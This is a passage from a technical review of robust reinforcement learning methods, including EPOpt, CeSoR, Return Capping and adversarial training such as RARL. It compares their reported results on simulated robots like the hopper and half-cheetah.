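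They also bound the chance of escape. If a fraction β of episodes, larger than ε, share the same lowest return, the probability that a better trajectory enters any of the next n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\epsilon)^2}.$$

With EPOpt's N = 240 and ε = 0.1, and with β = 0.3, the bound on the probability of escape over 100 updates is below one in a million. Doubling the batch makes escape even less likely because the estimated cut-off is more accurate.

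The theorem requires exact ties, though, and the hopper's return varies continuously with speed and torque, so its gradient should not vanish in this way. The filter still discards the hopper's successes. Ties also do not always cause problems. Tetris scores are discrete, and Tamar and colleagues reported no trouble with them.

EPOpt's warm-up does not work for every task. Greenberg and colleagues report that in the maze, starting with an ordinary policy gradient only encourages the short path. Training on the average makes the long path rarer, and by the time ε drops there may be no long-path episodes left to learn from. The warm-up probably suits the hopper better, because a gait that does well on average is a reasonable starting point for one that also works on heavy robots.

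### CeSoR: sampling hard conditions

In 2022, Greenberg and colleagues proposed CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk) as a remedy. The algorithm is designed to sample hard conditions, but early in training it learns from both good and bad episodes.

The user describes the conditions with a probability distribution that has adjustable parameters φ. In the maze, these are the probability of a guard and the average payment, with true values of 0.2 and 32. Each update uses 400 episodes. CeSoR draws the conditions for 80 of them from the true distribution and for the other 320 from a version that it gradually makes harder. To correct for how often the hard conditions appear, it gives each of the 320 an importance weight, the probability of its conditions under the true distribution divided by their probability under the harder one.

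The cross-entropy method then updates φ. It selects the episodes with the lowest returns and fits the sampling distribution to their conditions. For the maze this only requires weighted averages, so if the worst episodes had frequent and expensive guards, the next batch will contain more of them. The selection threshold is the higher of the ε-quantile of the 80 reference returns and the 20% quantile of the other 320. The second value prevents the update from relying on only a handful of episodes. The reference episodes also keep other conditions in the batch, in case these become the hard ones as the policy changes.

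Finally, CeSoR takes a CVaR policy-gradient step with the importance weights and a relaxed risk level. At update m of M, the level is

$$\epsilon_m=\max\Big(\epsilon,\;1-(1-\epsilon)\frac{m}{0.8\,M}\Big).$$

In the maze, with 250 updates and a target of ε = 0.05, the level starts near 1, is 0.525 at update 100 and reaches 0.05 at update 200. The last 50 updates optimise the intended objective. Greenberg and colleagues report these test returns:

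| Method in the Guarded Maze | Average return | CVaR at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR's average return was 2 points lower, but its CVaR was 56 points higher. Both the sampler and the relaxed risk level were necessary. With only the sampler, the agent had the same blindness as before, and with only the relaxed risk level, it learned the short path.

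Greenberg and colleagues explain that relaxing the risk level lets the good episodes into training while the sampler preserves risk aversion. That explanation is incomplete, because the importance weights should cancel the oversampling on average, so the sampler should only make the gradient less noisy. Clipping may be part of the answer, since the experiments limited the weights to between 1/5 and 5, which could give episodes with a large guard penalty more influence than an exact correction would.

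The other two tasks used ε = 0.01, so an ordinary CVaR gradient uses only four episodes out of 400. In a driving game, the agent had to follow another car closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leading car chose a new action every 1.5 seconds and braked hard with a probability of 0.002. CeSoR lowered the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The ordinary CVaR gradient did worse than the risk-neutral method even on CVaR.

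The third task was to allocate servers to user requests, with a sudden peak in demand once every 72 one-hour episodes on average. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% below that of the CVaR gradient and 44% below that of the risk-neutral method, while its average cost was only 7% above the risk-neutral method's. The CVaR gradient's policy ran eight servers all the time, whereas CeSoR's typically ran five and added more when a peak came.

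To use CeSoR, the designer must be able to set the training conditions and must know their true distribution well enough to compute the weights. EPOpt's source distribution already meets both requirements. The sampler needs no information about what the parameters do.

The family of distributions still has to fit the problem. In the server task, the sampler could make peaks more frequent but could not specify exactly one per episode, and it failed when Greenberg and colleagues raised the quantile from 20% to 30%.

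### Return Capping: keeping every trajectory

Mead and colleagues leave the sampling alone and change what a high return is worth. Their method, Return Capping, trains on every trajectory but counts any return above a cap C as C. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min(R,C)\big].$$

In the maze, an episode that reaches the target by the long path now has a much higher value in the update than a failed episode, so the update makes its actions more likely. The cap removes only the incentive to improve returns that are already good.

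The method applies the cap C step by step. If R_t is the total reward through step t, the reward at step t counts as min(R_t, C) − min(R_{t−1}, C). With a cap of 100 and a running total of 90, a reward of 20 counts as 10. Unlike EPOpt's policy, this policy also receives the running total as an input, because the policy with the best CVaR may have to act differently when its total is already high.

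Mead and colleagues prove that capping preserves the CVaR optimum if C equals the ε-quantile of returns under the CVaR-optimal policy π\*. The proof splits the capped average at ε:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)]=\int_0^{\epsilon}\min(\mathrm{VaR}_u,C)\,du+\int_{\epsilon}^{1}\min(\mathrm{VaR}_u,C)\,du\;\le\;\epsilon\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)+(1-\epsilon)\,C .$$

The first integral is at most ε times the policy's CVaR, because capping never raises a return. The second is at most (1 − ε)C. For π\*, both integrals equal these bounds, because its worst returns are all at or below C and the rest are at or above it. Any policy that maximises the capped average must match π\*'s total, which requires a CVaR at least as high as that of π\*.

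The argument is sound, but it relies on the correct cap, which nobody knows before training. Of the earlier policies A (100 in four of five domains, 0 in the fifth) and B (70 in all five), B has the better CVaR at ε = 0.4, and the correct cap is 70. With that cap, A averages 56 and B averages 70, so capping correctly selects B. With a cap of 100, A averages 80 and is wrongly selected, as it is with any cap above 87.5.

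In practice, the algorithm estimates the cap C from the current policy, moving it part of the way towards the ε-quantile of the latest batch of returns after each update. This can keep training at the wrong policy. If training has reached A, the cap settles at 100, the 0.4-quantile of A's returns, and at that cap A beats B. Discarding trajectories would not help here, because A is a local optimum of the CVaR itself. A policy that plays B in a few episodes and A in the rest has a lower CVaR than A alone. The theorem is about which policy is best and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

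If the cap is too low, all policies whose returns all exceed it look equally good, and the gradient vanishes when all returns exceed it. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the CVaR of π\*, which can't exceed the correct cap. They often used a value at or slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

They compared Return Capping with the gradient of Tamar and colleagues and with a stronger method, CVaR-PPO. CVaR-PPO uses proximal policy optimization, which also limits the size of each update, and trains both the policy and its value baseline on only the worst fraction of trajectories. It is therefore fairly close to EPOpt without the warm-up.

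Each method had six training runs at ε = 0.05 in a harder version of the Guarded Maze, with no limit on the total step cost. Return Capping found the long path in all six runs. CVaR-PPO found it in two, took the short path in one and failed to reach the target in three. The plain CVaR gradient never reached the target. In a simpler maze with discrete positions, at ε = 0.2, both Return Capping and CVaR-PPO reliably found the best path, but Return Capping needed about half as many environment steps.

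The advantage was smaller in a route-planning task on roads with uncertain travel times, where CVaR-PPO performed about as well. However, two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the goal, and the main comparison leaves them out. In a six-round betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the plain CVaR gradient learned to bet almost nothing. Return Capping learned a policy with a better CVaR than either alternative.

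The minimum cap strongly affected the results in both mazes. The theoretically correct value gave the worst results, and training with it converged to the short path. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap favours whichever successful path is easier to find, while a low cap makes the policy indifferent to path length at first and allows exploration.

In a modified version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, the do-nothing value was too low for consistent success, so the researchers used the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a risk-neutral policy instead. Training that policy took another 400,000 environment steps.

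Return Capping therefore needs no control over the training conditions, but it needs a sensible minimum cap. For the hopper, the return of about 1,000 that a robot earns by standing still would be a safe minimum, and the policy from EPOpt's warm-up might provide a higher one. These tests don't show whether either repair would improve EPOpt on its own problem, because the risks came from guards, traffic, demand peaks and bets, and none of the tasks varied a robot's mass or friction.

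## What selecting hard domains gains in controlled tests

Rajeswaran and colleagues did vary mass and friction on two simulated robots, the hopper and the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that also moves in a vertical plane. It has eight body parts, and its policy turns 18 numbers about the robot's state into six joint torques. The reward has the same form as the hopper's, but the penalty for large torques is a hundred times higher.

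For each robot, the source distribution covered four parameters. Each parameter followed a normal distribution with a lower and an upper limit:

| Parameter | Hopper: mean ± standard deviation (limits) | Half-cheetah: mean ± standard deviation (limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3.0 to 9.0) | 6.0 ± 1.5 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Ground friction | 2.0 ± 0.25 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 ± 0.1 (0.3 to 0.7) |
| Joint damping | 2.5 ± 1.0 (1.0 to 4.0) | 1.5 ± 0.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
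| Joint inertia | 1.0 ± 0.25 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 ± 0.04 (0.05 to 0.2) |

The main tests used the same simulator and the same kinds of variation as training, so they measure robustness to parameter values the designer allowed for. Separate experiments left the mass out of the ensemble or updated the ensemble with data from the target.

The simplest comparison varied only the hopper's torso mass. The three policies that each trained on a single mass failed at masses close to the one they trained on. An EPOpt policy with ε = 0.1, trained on masses from the distribution in the table, succeeded at almost every mass tested and lost almost no performance at any of them. But this policy trained on many masses instead of one, and on the worst tenth of its episodes instead of all of them, so either change could explain the result. Separating their effects requires a policy that trains on the whole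 ensemble with ε = 1.

### Ensemble and selection in the hopper results

Rajeswaran and colleagues included such a policy when they varied all four parameters. They also trained policies at seven smaller values of ε, and one on a single hopper with the mean parameters, which are the designer's best estimate. All the policies were trained with the same amount of simulation and then tested on a grid of parameter values. The last column of this table shows how often the return was below 2,500, the level that roughly separates a full episode of hopping from a fall. These figures are rough estimates made by drawing straight lines between the reported percentiles.

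| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | Below 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 | 67% |
| ε = 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 | 34% |
| ε = 0.75 | 3133 | 952 | 1005 | 1516 | 2187 | 3363 | 32% |
| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 | 34% |
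| ε = 0.4 | 3126 | 869 | 1013 | 1241 | 3114 | 3412 | 20% |
| ε = 0.3 | 3121 | 706 | 1461 | 1635 | 3251 | 3395 | 18% |
| ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 | 17% |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 | 9% |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 | 9% |

The ensemble accounts for the whole improvement in mean return. Training on the ensemble instead of the single hopper, with ε = 1, raised the mean return by 1,514. Selecting the worst tenth then lowered it by 161, or 5%.

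Training on the ensemble raised the 10th-percentile return by 940, and selection raised it by another 1,494. About two-thirds of the returns were low enough to count as falls (below 2,500) after training on the best estimate, about one-third after training on the ensemble, and about one in eleven after training on its worst tenth. So the ensemble removed around half of the falls, and selection removed around three-quarters of those that remained. Selection did this with less training data. The ε = 0.1 policy learned from 26,400 of its 48,000 episodes, while the ε = 1 policy learned from all of them.

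Selection appears to have a larger effect on the 10th percentile, which rose from 1,354 to 2,848, than on the other figures in the table. The hopper's returns form two groups, with successful episodes above 3,000 and episodes in which it falls mostly below 2,000. A percentile jumps when it passes from one group to the other. Between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile rose by more than 1,000, while the 5th rose by only 91 and the 25th fell slightly. The 10th percentile jumped because the share of failures dropped from somewhat above 10% to somewhat below it. The 5th percentile was still only 1,618 at ε = 0.1, so the robot kept falling in some domains.

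Robustness fell before it improved as ε got smaller. The 5th percentile was lower at ε = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4 than at ε = 1. The ε = 0.5 policy did no better than the ε = 1 policy even on the cases it trained for. By the same straight-line estimate, its average return between the 5th percentile and the median was about 2,150, against 2,190 for the ε = 1 policy and 3,070 for the ε = 0.1 policy. Rajeswaran and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs, so the dip could be bad luck in one run. Luck is a less likely explanation for the advantage of small values, since all four settings from 0.3 down to 0.05 had a clearly better 5th percentile than ε = 1.

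Lowering ε below 0.1 seems a poor trade-off. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered mean return by 174 points, more than going from 1 to 0.1 did, and raised the 5th percentile by only 44 points. Each update at ε = 0.05 used only 12 episodes, which may be too few for a reliable gradient.

These percentiles describe the test grid, not the source distribution. If the grid was evenly spaced between the limits, it contained a much larger share of extreme robots than training did. Masses between 8 and 9, for example, make up about 7% of the source distribution but a sixth of its range. The grid therefore probably exaggerates how often a robot from the source distribution would fall. It may also understate how much selection lowers returns, because easy robots are more common in the source distribution. At the 90th percentile, where the robot falls under neither policy, the ε = 0.1 policy earned about 200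 points less than the ε = 1 policy (3,396 against 3,604).

Rajeswaran and colleagues also mapped performance across mass and friction, the two parameters with the strongest effect. On the hopper, the policy trained with ε = 0.1 performed well over a wider range of masses and frictions than the other two policies, and it also had a clear advantage in the 10th percentile of returns. They report the same pattern for the half-cheetah, but only as a map, with no table of ε settings. The evidence for how much of the gain comes from the ensemble and how much from selection is therefore limited to the hopper.

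### An independent test on six tasks

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested EPOpt on a wider set of problems. Two were versions of the hopper and half-cheetah from another software package, Roboschool. The other four were smaller tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole), pushing a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and keeping a single pendulum upright (Pendulum).

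Each task had two or three adjustable parameters and came in three regimes. In the fixed regime, the parameters kept their default values. In the random regime, each parameter took a new value every episode, drawn from an interval around its default. In the extreme regime, every parameter's value came from above or below that interval. For example, the pendulum's length was 1 in the fixed regime, between 0.75 and 1.25 in the random regime, and either between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5 in the extreme regime.

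Packer and colleagues counted successes instead of comparing returns. The hopper and half-cheetah had to walk 20 metres, and the pendulum had to stay within 60 degrees of vertical for the last 100 of 200 steps. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and then tested it on 1,000. They repeated the experiment five times, including the search for good learning rates and other settings.

They combined EPOpt with two ordinary algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C updates the policy after every few steps, using a learned estimate of future reward. Their *interpolation* score is the success rate of a policy trained and tested in the random regime. This is the closest match to the tests by Rajeswaran and colleagues.

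EPOpt with PPO averaged 85.15% on interpolation over the six tasks, against 70.57% for PPO alone and 76.63% for A2C alone. Nearly all of its advantage over PPO came from two tasks, as the success rates below show. These are rounded to whole percentages and are for networks without memory, which generally worked best for PPO and EPOpt with PPO.

| Task | A2C, interpolation | PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | A2C, extrapolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
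|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 73 | 73 | 69 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 86 | 74 |
| MountainCar | 84 | 84 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 32 | 77 | 90 | 0 | 55 |
| Half-cheetah | 92 | 95 | 99 | 41 | 39 | 53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 40 | 81 | 2 | 10 | 21 |

On the hopper task, EPOpt doubled PPO's success rate, which agrees with the original paper. Success rates varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points for EPOpt and 17 for PPO. On four of the six tasks, PPO with an ordinary ensemble did about as well as EPOpt, and there was little room for improvement.

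The Pendulum result is suspicious. PPO alone failed in all five runs even on the fixed pendulum, whereas EPOpt with PPO succeeded every time. The fixed regime has no ensemble, so episodes differ only in their random starting positions and the policy's random actions. It would be odd if training on the worst tenth of such episodes made that much difference.

Batch size is a more likely explanation. EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes before each update, or 20,000 steps for the pendulum, whereas ordinary PPO used batches of 128, 256 or 512 steps. For the hopper, 512 steps cover about half of a full episode. If only one simulator ran at a time, a PPO update could use data from a single hopper, while an EPOpt update began with a sample of 100 different ones. The comparison between PPO and EPOpt with PPO therefore mixes the effect of selecting hard domains with the effect of larger and more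 varied batches. A run of EPOpt with ε = 1 throughout would have separated the two effects, but Packer and colleagues do not report one.

EPOpt also had little time to benefit from selection. It used ε = 1 for its first 100 updates, which took 10,000 of the 15,000 episodes. The remaining 5,000 episodes were enough for 50 updates at ε = 0.1, each based on 10 episodes. Only 500 episodes therefore contributed to learning in the phase that distinguishes EPOpt from an ordinary ensemble method, compared with 2,400 in the original hopper experiment. That may be too few to show what selection can do, and it makes selection less likely to be the sole cause of the large improvement on the hopper.

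### Did ordinary algorithms extrapolate better?

Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalise well and that EPOpt outperforms them only when combined with PPO. Their extrapolation scores seem to support the stronger conclusion that an ordinary algorithm generalises better than one designed to generalise. A2C alone had the highest average, 63.72%, followed by EPOpt with PPO at 59.26% and PPO alone at 48.37%.

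Packer and colleagues' extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates. Two are for policies trained in the fixed regime and tested in the random and extreme regimes, and the third is for policies trained in the random regime and tested in the extreme one. EPOpt has no ensemble to select from when it trains in the fixed regime, so most of the score measures something the method was never meant to do. Training on unlucky episodes may even be harmful there. On the fixed hopper, EPOpt with PPO succeeded in 59% of episodes and PPO alone in 86%. The standard deviation for EPOpt was 48 points, about what would result if three runs almost always succeeded and two failed completely.

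The most relevant test for EPOpt is to train in the random regime and test in the extreme one. Packer and colleagues publish only the combined score, even in their supplement, and the score for this setting can't be calculated from it. It is therefore unknown whether EPOpt or A2C performs better on extreme domains after training on an ensemble.

A geometric mean is also zero if any one of its components is zero. PPO failed on the fixed pendulum, so its extrapolation score on that task was 0, regardless of how well it performed after training on random pendulums. A2C's lead also comes from Pendulum. Without that task, the averages are 58.4% for A2C, 58.0% for PPO and 60.2% for EPOpt with PPO, which are too close to support a ranking.

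The extreme regime may not be harder. On MountainCar, both ordinary algorithms scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme regime contains many easy settings, such as a light car with a strong push, and a map of A2C's rewards supported this. A robust policy has little room to improve on an ordinary one in such settings.

EPOpt with A2C failed, averaging 7.68% on interpolation and 2.35% on extrapolation, and it never succeeded on Acrobot, Pendulum, half-cheetah or hopper. Selecting hard domains probably had little to do with this, since the same combination also failed on those four tasks in the fixed regime, and two-thirds of the training took place at ε = 1. EPOpt seems a bad match for an algorithm that depends on frequent updates. A2C normally makes many small updates, in these experiments after every 5, 10 or 15 steps. With EPOpt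 it had to wait for a batch of 100 complete episodes, and training included only 150 batches. Packer and colleagues tried learning rates up to ten times higher for this combination, but that evidently did not compensate.

Packer and colleagues also tested RL², a method that trains a network with memory to recognise its domain during two episodes and adapt to it. It scored 46.32% on interpolation with A2C and 29.93% with PPO. They attribute these poor results mainly to the difficulty of training the network, so the results are weak evidence about adaptive policies in general.

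### What an ensemble does without selection

Packer and colleagues' videos show that training on an ensemble alone changed how a robot moved. Half-cheetahs trained with A2C or PPO in the random and extreme regimes tended to lean forward and take shorter, stiffer steps. This gait was slower, but it helped the robot keep its balance after violent leaps and recover when it landed on its face. The success rate does not reflect the loss of speed because it only measures whether the robot covers 20 metres.

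Other experiments suggest that an ensemble raises average performance more reliably than it prevents failures. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares domain randomization with training that also has to meet safety limits but uses no ensemble. Domain randomization trained on half of the test environments and earned 14% more reward on average. It met the safety limits in only 76% of test cases, a lower share than either of two methods that explicitly trained for robustness. When training varied a different parameter from the one that changed in the test, the ensemble helped little.

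A policy trained on an ensemble can perform poorly even on domains within the training range. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), domain randomization did much worse than expected on the half-cheetah, even though the policy had trained on the masses and frictions used in the test. Training against adversaries that disturbed the robot gave better results on those domains. With better-chosen ranges, domain randomization became the most robust method. The paper's explanation is that a policy can specialise in part of a badly chosen range and remain brittle elsewhere, and that the optimisation may also have been difficult.

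EPOpt is supposed to prevent that kind of specialisation. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) provides indirect evidence that it does. Its method learns the range of training domains together with the policy, so the range can drift towards robots that earn high rewards easily. On a hopper of varying torso size, combining the method with EPOpt, which kept the worst 10 of 100 trajectories, produced a wider learned range than ordinary PPO did. The range ran from about 0 to 0.14, more than covering the test range of 0.01 to 0.09. Training with EPOpt on the learned range also led to returns above 3,000 in about half the time needed with EPOpt on a fixed wide range. This second comparison does not isolate the effect of selection, because both policies used it.

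### Later comparisons

Few later studies put EPOpt, or any CVaR objective over domains, directly against plain domain randomization. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, included EPOpt among the baselines for a new method on six simulated robot tasks. Their method also ranks domains by the policy's performance, but its weights decrease gradually instead of dropping to zero at a cut-off. If a fraction x of the source distribution is harder for the policy than a given domain, one version gives that domain the weight

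$$W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k.$$

At k = 0 all domains count equally, and as k grows the objective approaches the worst case. You and colleagues report that their method was comparable to the best baselines in both average and worst-case performance, and better on their own weighted measure. The second result is unsurprising because the baselines were not trained for that measure.

Recent evidence is especially limited. In *Fast and Robust*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare plain averaging, CVaR selection and their own method for training policies that must adapt to new domains with little or no further experience. They object that CVaR selection has to evaluate the policy in many domains to find the difficult ones. Their method instead trains a model to predict difficulty, and chooses domains that are both hard and different from one another. They report that it produces more robust policies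 than existing methods on standard benchmarks. This supports concentrating on hard domains, but not necessarily EPOpt's way of finding them.

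## Other ways to choose the hard cases

EPOpt draws domains at random and keeps the ones in which the policy does worst, so it relies on chance to find the hard cases. If only one hopper in a thousand has the combination of mass and friction that makes the policy fail, nearly four out of five batches of 240 contain no such hopper. CeSoR's sampler reduces this problem by drawing hard conditions more often. Other methods search for hard cases directly, usually with an adversary, a second learner that earns reward when the policy fails. These methods differ in what the adversary controls and in what keeps it from making the task impossible.

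### RARL: forces from a second network

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, object to EPOpt, arguing that nobody can list every parameter in which a real system might differ from its simulator. They propose treating modelling errors as extra forces on the robot. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion. The idea comes from H∞ control, a form of robust control that treats disturbances as an opponent's moves.

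Their method, RARL, trains two networks. The protagonist is the policy itself. The adversary observes the same state and applies forces to body parts that the designer has chosen. On the hopper it pushes the foot, and on the half-cheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. If μ is the protagonist's policy and ν the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t^{1},a_t^{2})\Big],$$

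where a¹ is the robot's action and a² the force. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed.

The protagonist trains for several updates against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against the frozen protagonist, and the cycle repeats. Both use TRPO and networks of the same size as EPOpt's. The adversary learned forces that made mechanical sense. It pushed against the hopper's forward motion while the hopper was in the air, and it offset gravity and reduced friction while the foot was on the ground.

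RARL's adversary can apply force only up to a set maximum. Pinto and colleagues compare this limit to the percentile in CVaR, since a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse trajectories. The comparison is loose because CVaR limits how far an adversary can shift probabilities over the whole episode, while RARL's adversary can use its full force at every step, and no formula converts a force into a value of ε. Pinto and colleagues also warn that very large forces make learning unstable.

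"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" compares 50 policies per task trained with RARL to 50 trained with plain TRPO, each from a different random start. Even when tested without disturbances, RARL had the higher mean return on the half-cheetah, the hopper, a two-legged walker and a simulated swimmer. The best single policies were closer. RARL's best half-cheetah policy earned 5,444 against TRPO's 5,093, but its best hopper policy earned 3,590 against 3,614. On the hopper, the benefit seems to have come mainly from fewer bad training runs.

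The more relevant test changed the torso mass and the friction after training at a single value of each. RARL's policies lost less performance than the TRPO policies on the hopper and half-cheetah. This is evidence that training with harmful forces can prepare a policy for wrong parameters. However, the TRPO policies had trained with no perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching for harmful forces works better than training on an ensemble. All of these tests were in simulation.

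### Divergence and overfitting

Alternating training can fail even in a very simple game. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, give an example in which the protagonist chooses a number x to maximise, and the adversary a number y to minimise, the function

$$h(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy .$$

The solution is x = y = 0. If the players take turns playing their best responses, the protagonist sets x = αy/2 and the adversary then sets y = −αx/2. Each round multiplies y by −α²/4, so the players move away from the solution when α > 2. At α = 3, y goes from 1 to −2.25 to about 5.1. If both players instead take small gradient steps at the same time, they reach the solution. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from it shrinks by about 15% per step.

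RARL stops each phase after a fixed number of updates, usually well short of a best response, so the example is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that RARL diverges. According to Tanabe and colleagues, stopping early leaves another difficulty. Each player's value estimates don't account for the other's current behavior, so the environment seems to change whenever the other player learns.

A policy can also learn to beat only the adversary it trained against. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* tested this with an adversary that adds its own output to the policy's motor commands. The commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the adversary could add at most 0.25 in either direction. After training, the researchers swapped adversaries between runs that differed only in their random seed. Each policy earned a high return against its own adversary and a very low one against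 any of the others. A designer would normally look at the return at the end of training, which did not reveal this problem.

The researchers illustrate the problem with a robot that has to walk east in a wind. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall when the wind stops or comes from the south. A deterministic adversary always takes the same action in a given state, so the robot doesn't learn that a strong wind might come from either side. In game theory, such problems may have no equilibrium unless the players can choose at random among several complete policies.

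Their remedy is a population of adversaries. Each episode uses one adversary, drawn at random, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. They differ because they start from different random weights and see different data. Nothing in the objective forces them apart. The researchers compared average returns over ten training runs on eight held-out tests, which raised the friction of some body parts and lowered that of others:

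| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using three adversaries instead of one helped the hopper a lot but barely helped the ant. Domain randomization had the advantage of training directly on varied masses and frictions, and it led on two of the three robots. It failed on the half-cheetah because of the badly chosen friction range described earlier. On a separate grid of masses and frictions, the hopper's return was slightly lower with one adversary (1,094) than with none (1,182), but three adversaries raised it to 2,039.

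The hopper's test returns rose as the population grew to three adversaries and then generally declined, perhaps because the total amount of simulation was fixed and each adversary received a smaller share of it. The researchers say they have no compelling theory of why populations help. A larger group may simply be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They also suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because they had chosen by hand where its forces acted.

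### Restraining the adversary

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, leave a single adversary in place and change its incentive. RARL's adversary gains from any additional damage, so it tends to push as hard as it can. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), makes it account for the force it uses:

$$\frac{J_1}{J_2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\big]} .$$

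Here c is a cost, such as the squared angle of a pole that should stand upright, and w is the adversary's force. The policy minimises the ratio and the adversary maximises it. Training uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose gradient for the adversary's weights φ is

$$\frac{\nabla_\phi J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla_\phi J_2}{J_2}.$$

A force that is 1% stronger everywhere raises J₂ by about 2%, so it benefits the adversary only if it raises the cost by more than that. The policy's gradient still points towards lower cost, as in RARL, and only its size changes. The force also still has a hard limit.

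As written, the ratio grows without bound as the force approaches zero, because some cost remains even without a disturbance. An adversary could therefore score highly by barely pushing. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator in the gradient for numerical stability, which also weakens this incentive. The ratio resembles the one that H∞ control uses to bound the effect of disturbances, but Lee and Lee state that CoDRA has no such formal guarantee.

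They tested CoDRA on two balancing tasks, a single and a double pendulum on a cart, with 20 training runs per method. On the double pendulum with a constant sideways force of 4, CoDRA's average cost was 2.63, compared with 5.13 for RARL, the next best. CoDRA fell in 8% of episodes, while the five methods in the main comparison fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA's average cost was 7.29 and RARL's was 8.01, and CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes.

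RARL did better than CoDRA on the single pendulum. Its cost was 0.59 without a disturbance and 28.48 at a force of 6, compared with 1.91 and 34.14. In this task a fall did not end the episode, and ordinary training already coped fairly well with pushes. Lee and Lee suggest that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one would do the most damage. That fits both results, but they come from only two tasks.

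The gains carried over less reliably when the masses were wrong. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine mass combinations on the double pendulum, but with a light lower link and a heavy upper one its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for the best method. Its average advantage over training with random forces, across all nine combinations, was not statistically significant. The tests also used constant forces, so they did not show how the policy would perform against a new adversary, where the policies in the population experiments had failed.

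An earlier remedy, *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), gradually increases the adversary's challenge. It also replaces the symmetric game with a leader-follower game, so that the leader's update accounts for the follower's response. It reports a clear improvement over robust and ordinary methods, again on two tasks.

Another option is to have no adversary network. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, calculate the worst change to the next action whenever they update the value estimate:

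$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le b}\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

The limit b is the largest change δ allowed in any motor command. A few gradient steps on Q find an approximately worst δ, so the method needs no extra episodes to train an opponent. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact version converges to the best policy against such changes, but the proof doesn't carry over to neural networks, which only approximate Q. In practice, Nie and colleagues also train a second, ordinary value estimate and let the designer set the balance between normal and worst-case performance.

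*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged. The robot plans at run time with a learned model of its own motion, and the planner shifts each predicted next state, within a set radius, towards states of lower value. The designer can therefore choose how cautious the robot is after training. The method made a trained hopper more robust to changes in mass and friction. Increasing the radius helped up to a point, after which performance declined. The planner also had to stop looking ahead where several learned models disagreed. Without that rule, a simulated arm did worse than it had with no extra planning.

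### Direct search over simulator parameters

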